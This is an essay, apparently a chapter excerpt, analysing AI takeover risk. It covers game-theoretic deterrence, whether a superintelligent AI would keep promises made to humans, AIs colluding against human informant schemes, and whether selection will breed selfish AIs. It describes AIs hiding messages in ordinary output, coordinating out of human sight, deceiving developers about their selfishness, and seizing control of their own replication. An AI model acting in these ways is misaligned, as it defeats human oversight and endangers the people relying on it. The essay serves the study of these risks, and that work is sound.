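Existing economic ties can also discourage attack by making victory less valuable, but they must do so for both sides. Suppose humans depend so heavily on AI services that a successful attack on a peaceful AI would earn them only 2,000. They would then prefer peace if the AI were peaceful. But if the AI could still get 5,000 by attacking, it would attack, and humans who expected this would attack too. Peace becomes an equilibrium only if the AI's payoff from a lone attack also falls below 3,000.

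Rights would also give an AI property and contracts to lose, so courts could deter it with fines, but only while they can enforce their judgments against AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights which benefit both sides avoid the usual temptation to attack a rival before it grows too strong. But if humans expected AIs to stop needing them, humans would, like a declining power, have a reason to strike while they still could.

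### Promises made by a young AI

While humans are still the stronger side, they might offer to let an AI grow into a superintelligence if it promises to spend part of the universe's resources on human welfare. This bargain would depend on the AI keeping its word after humans had nothing left to offer, unlike the proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which depends on continuing gains from trade.

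*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a much stronger agent would not have reason to cooperate. People often keep promises even when they could get away with breaking them, which the essay explains as an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation was valuable in small groups, and a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than a habit of calculating when reputation mattered. AI training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Even people often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side, as European colonists did when they broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

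The AI would have no practical reason to pay either, because nobody could punish it. In theory, humans could get round this by releasing only an AI that would keep its promise, but they would have to recognise one. Suppose they release a promise-keeper with probability k and a promise-breaker with probability b. If the promised share is f, an AI that has to settle its intentions before the inspection does better as a promise-keeper when

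k(1 − f) > b.

If the share is half the universe, a promise-keeper must be more than twice as likely to be released as a promise-breaker. If the share is 1%, a promise-keeper needs to be only slightly more than 1% likelier to be released. Humans could therefore use a less reliable inspection if they asked for a smaller share. But if the inspection is no better than guesswork, k equals b and the AI gains by breaking its promise, however small the share.

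Even a fairly good inspection might not be enough to make an AI keep its side of a deal. Once it is a superintelligence, the AI could work out whether the inspectors could have recognised its particular intentions. If they could not, its release did not depend on those intentions, and it gains nothing by keeping the deal. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* compares humans to a buyer who cannot tell a working used car from a broken one. A dealer who is honest with mechanics might still cheat this buyer. The essay allows that weaker AIs may keep their deals but doubts that they can bind the very different systems they might become.

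An agent that cooperates reliably with its equals need not be kind to humans. It cooperates because doing so gets it more of what it wants, and it can exploit anyone who would cooperate regardless, as PrudentBot does in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two superintelligences might be able to examine each other closely enough to make binding agreements. Humans would gain nothing from this ability unless they could examine a superintelligence equally well, and people who understood AI minds that thoroughly might instead be able to build one that shared their values.

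### Would AIs side with one another?

Thompson's second case depends on rivalry between AIs, and some people hope to use such rivalry. If several misaligned AIs want different things, humans could reward each one for reporting the others.

Suppose a group of AIs plans to seize human resources worth 100 and divide them equally, with a 90% chance of success. Each AI's expected share is 45 if there are two of them and 9 if there are ten. In this example, the larger conspiracy is easier to break, because humans need to win over only one of the ten and could offer that one more than 9 while keeping most of what they have.

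But the informer must believe that humans will pay it and not shut it down afterwards. Legal property rights might help. Humans must also be able to tell a true report from a false one and act on it in time. The AIs may have better ways to trust one another. They could communicate faster than people can follow, hide messages in ordinary output, or admit to their group only AIs whose code rules out informing. If they reason alike, they might even coordinate without communicating. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* suggests that two superintelligences could supervise the construction of a third that both trust and gradually hand power to it. Humans who could not check the new system's goals would have no way to secure a share.

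Rival colonial powers sometimes cooperated against the people they colonised, but they also fought one another, and some local peoples did better than others by choosing the right ally. AIs that partly share human values might likewise side with humans against AIs that do not. Developers can make it harder for AIs to conspire by limiting the AIs' memory and their contact with one another. The danger is greatest when AIs can verify one another's intentions but humans cannot verify theirs, because rivalry between the AIs then no longer ensures that any of them needs human help.

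### Wild evolution or domestication?

Competition might also change what AIs are like. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AIs. Selection occurs whenever individuals differ in ways that affect how many copies they leave and that later generations inherit. AI systems meet these conditions when developers build many versions and base new ones on the most successful.

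Altruism usually evolves between relatives or between individuals who can return favours. AIs are not related to people and would need human favours less as they became more capable. Companies that handed more decisions to effective AIs would outcompete more cautious rivals. Systems that deceived people or gathered power without getting caught could therefore spread, even if nobody wanted them to. If Hendrycks is right, a few generous AIs would not be enough to protect humans, because less generous AIs would displace the generous ones.

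Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses the term "natural selection" in two senses. The three conditions also cover the breeding of domestic animals, but his conclusion about selfishness depends on blind selection in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy, change or abandon.

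Commercial competition can also reward safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries, with the help of regulation. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at the airline Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But they acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its developers do not fully understand how it works.

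Domestication does not guarantee safety either. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies may select AIs for their ability to kill. Developers can select only for behaviour they can observe, so an AI that understood the process might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception does not explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but an AI whose selfishness came from another source, such as a flaw in training, would be just as dangerous.

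Selective breeding could even make AIs care about humans who are no longer useful to them. Human sympathy evolved among people who could help one another, yet many people care for animals that can never repay them. An AI with a similar disposition might treat humans well however weak they became, though this would come from its training rather than its foresight. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AIs "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. Domestication therefore protects humans only while they control which systems multiply, and a much stronger agent might be able to take that control.
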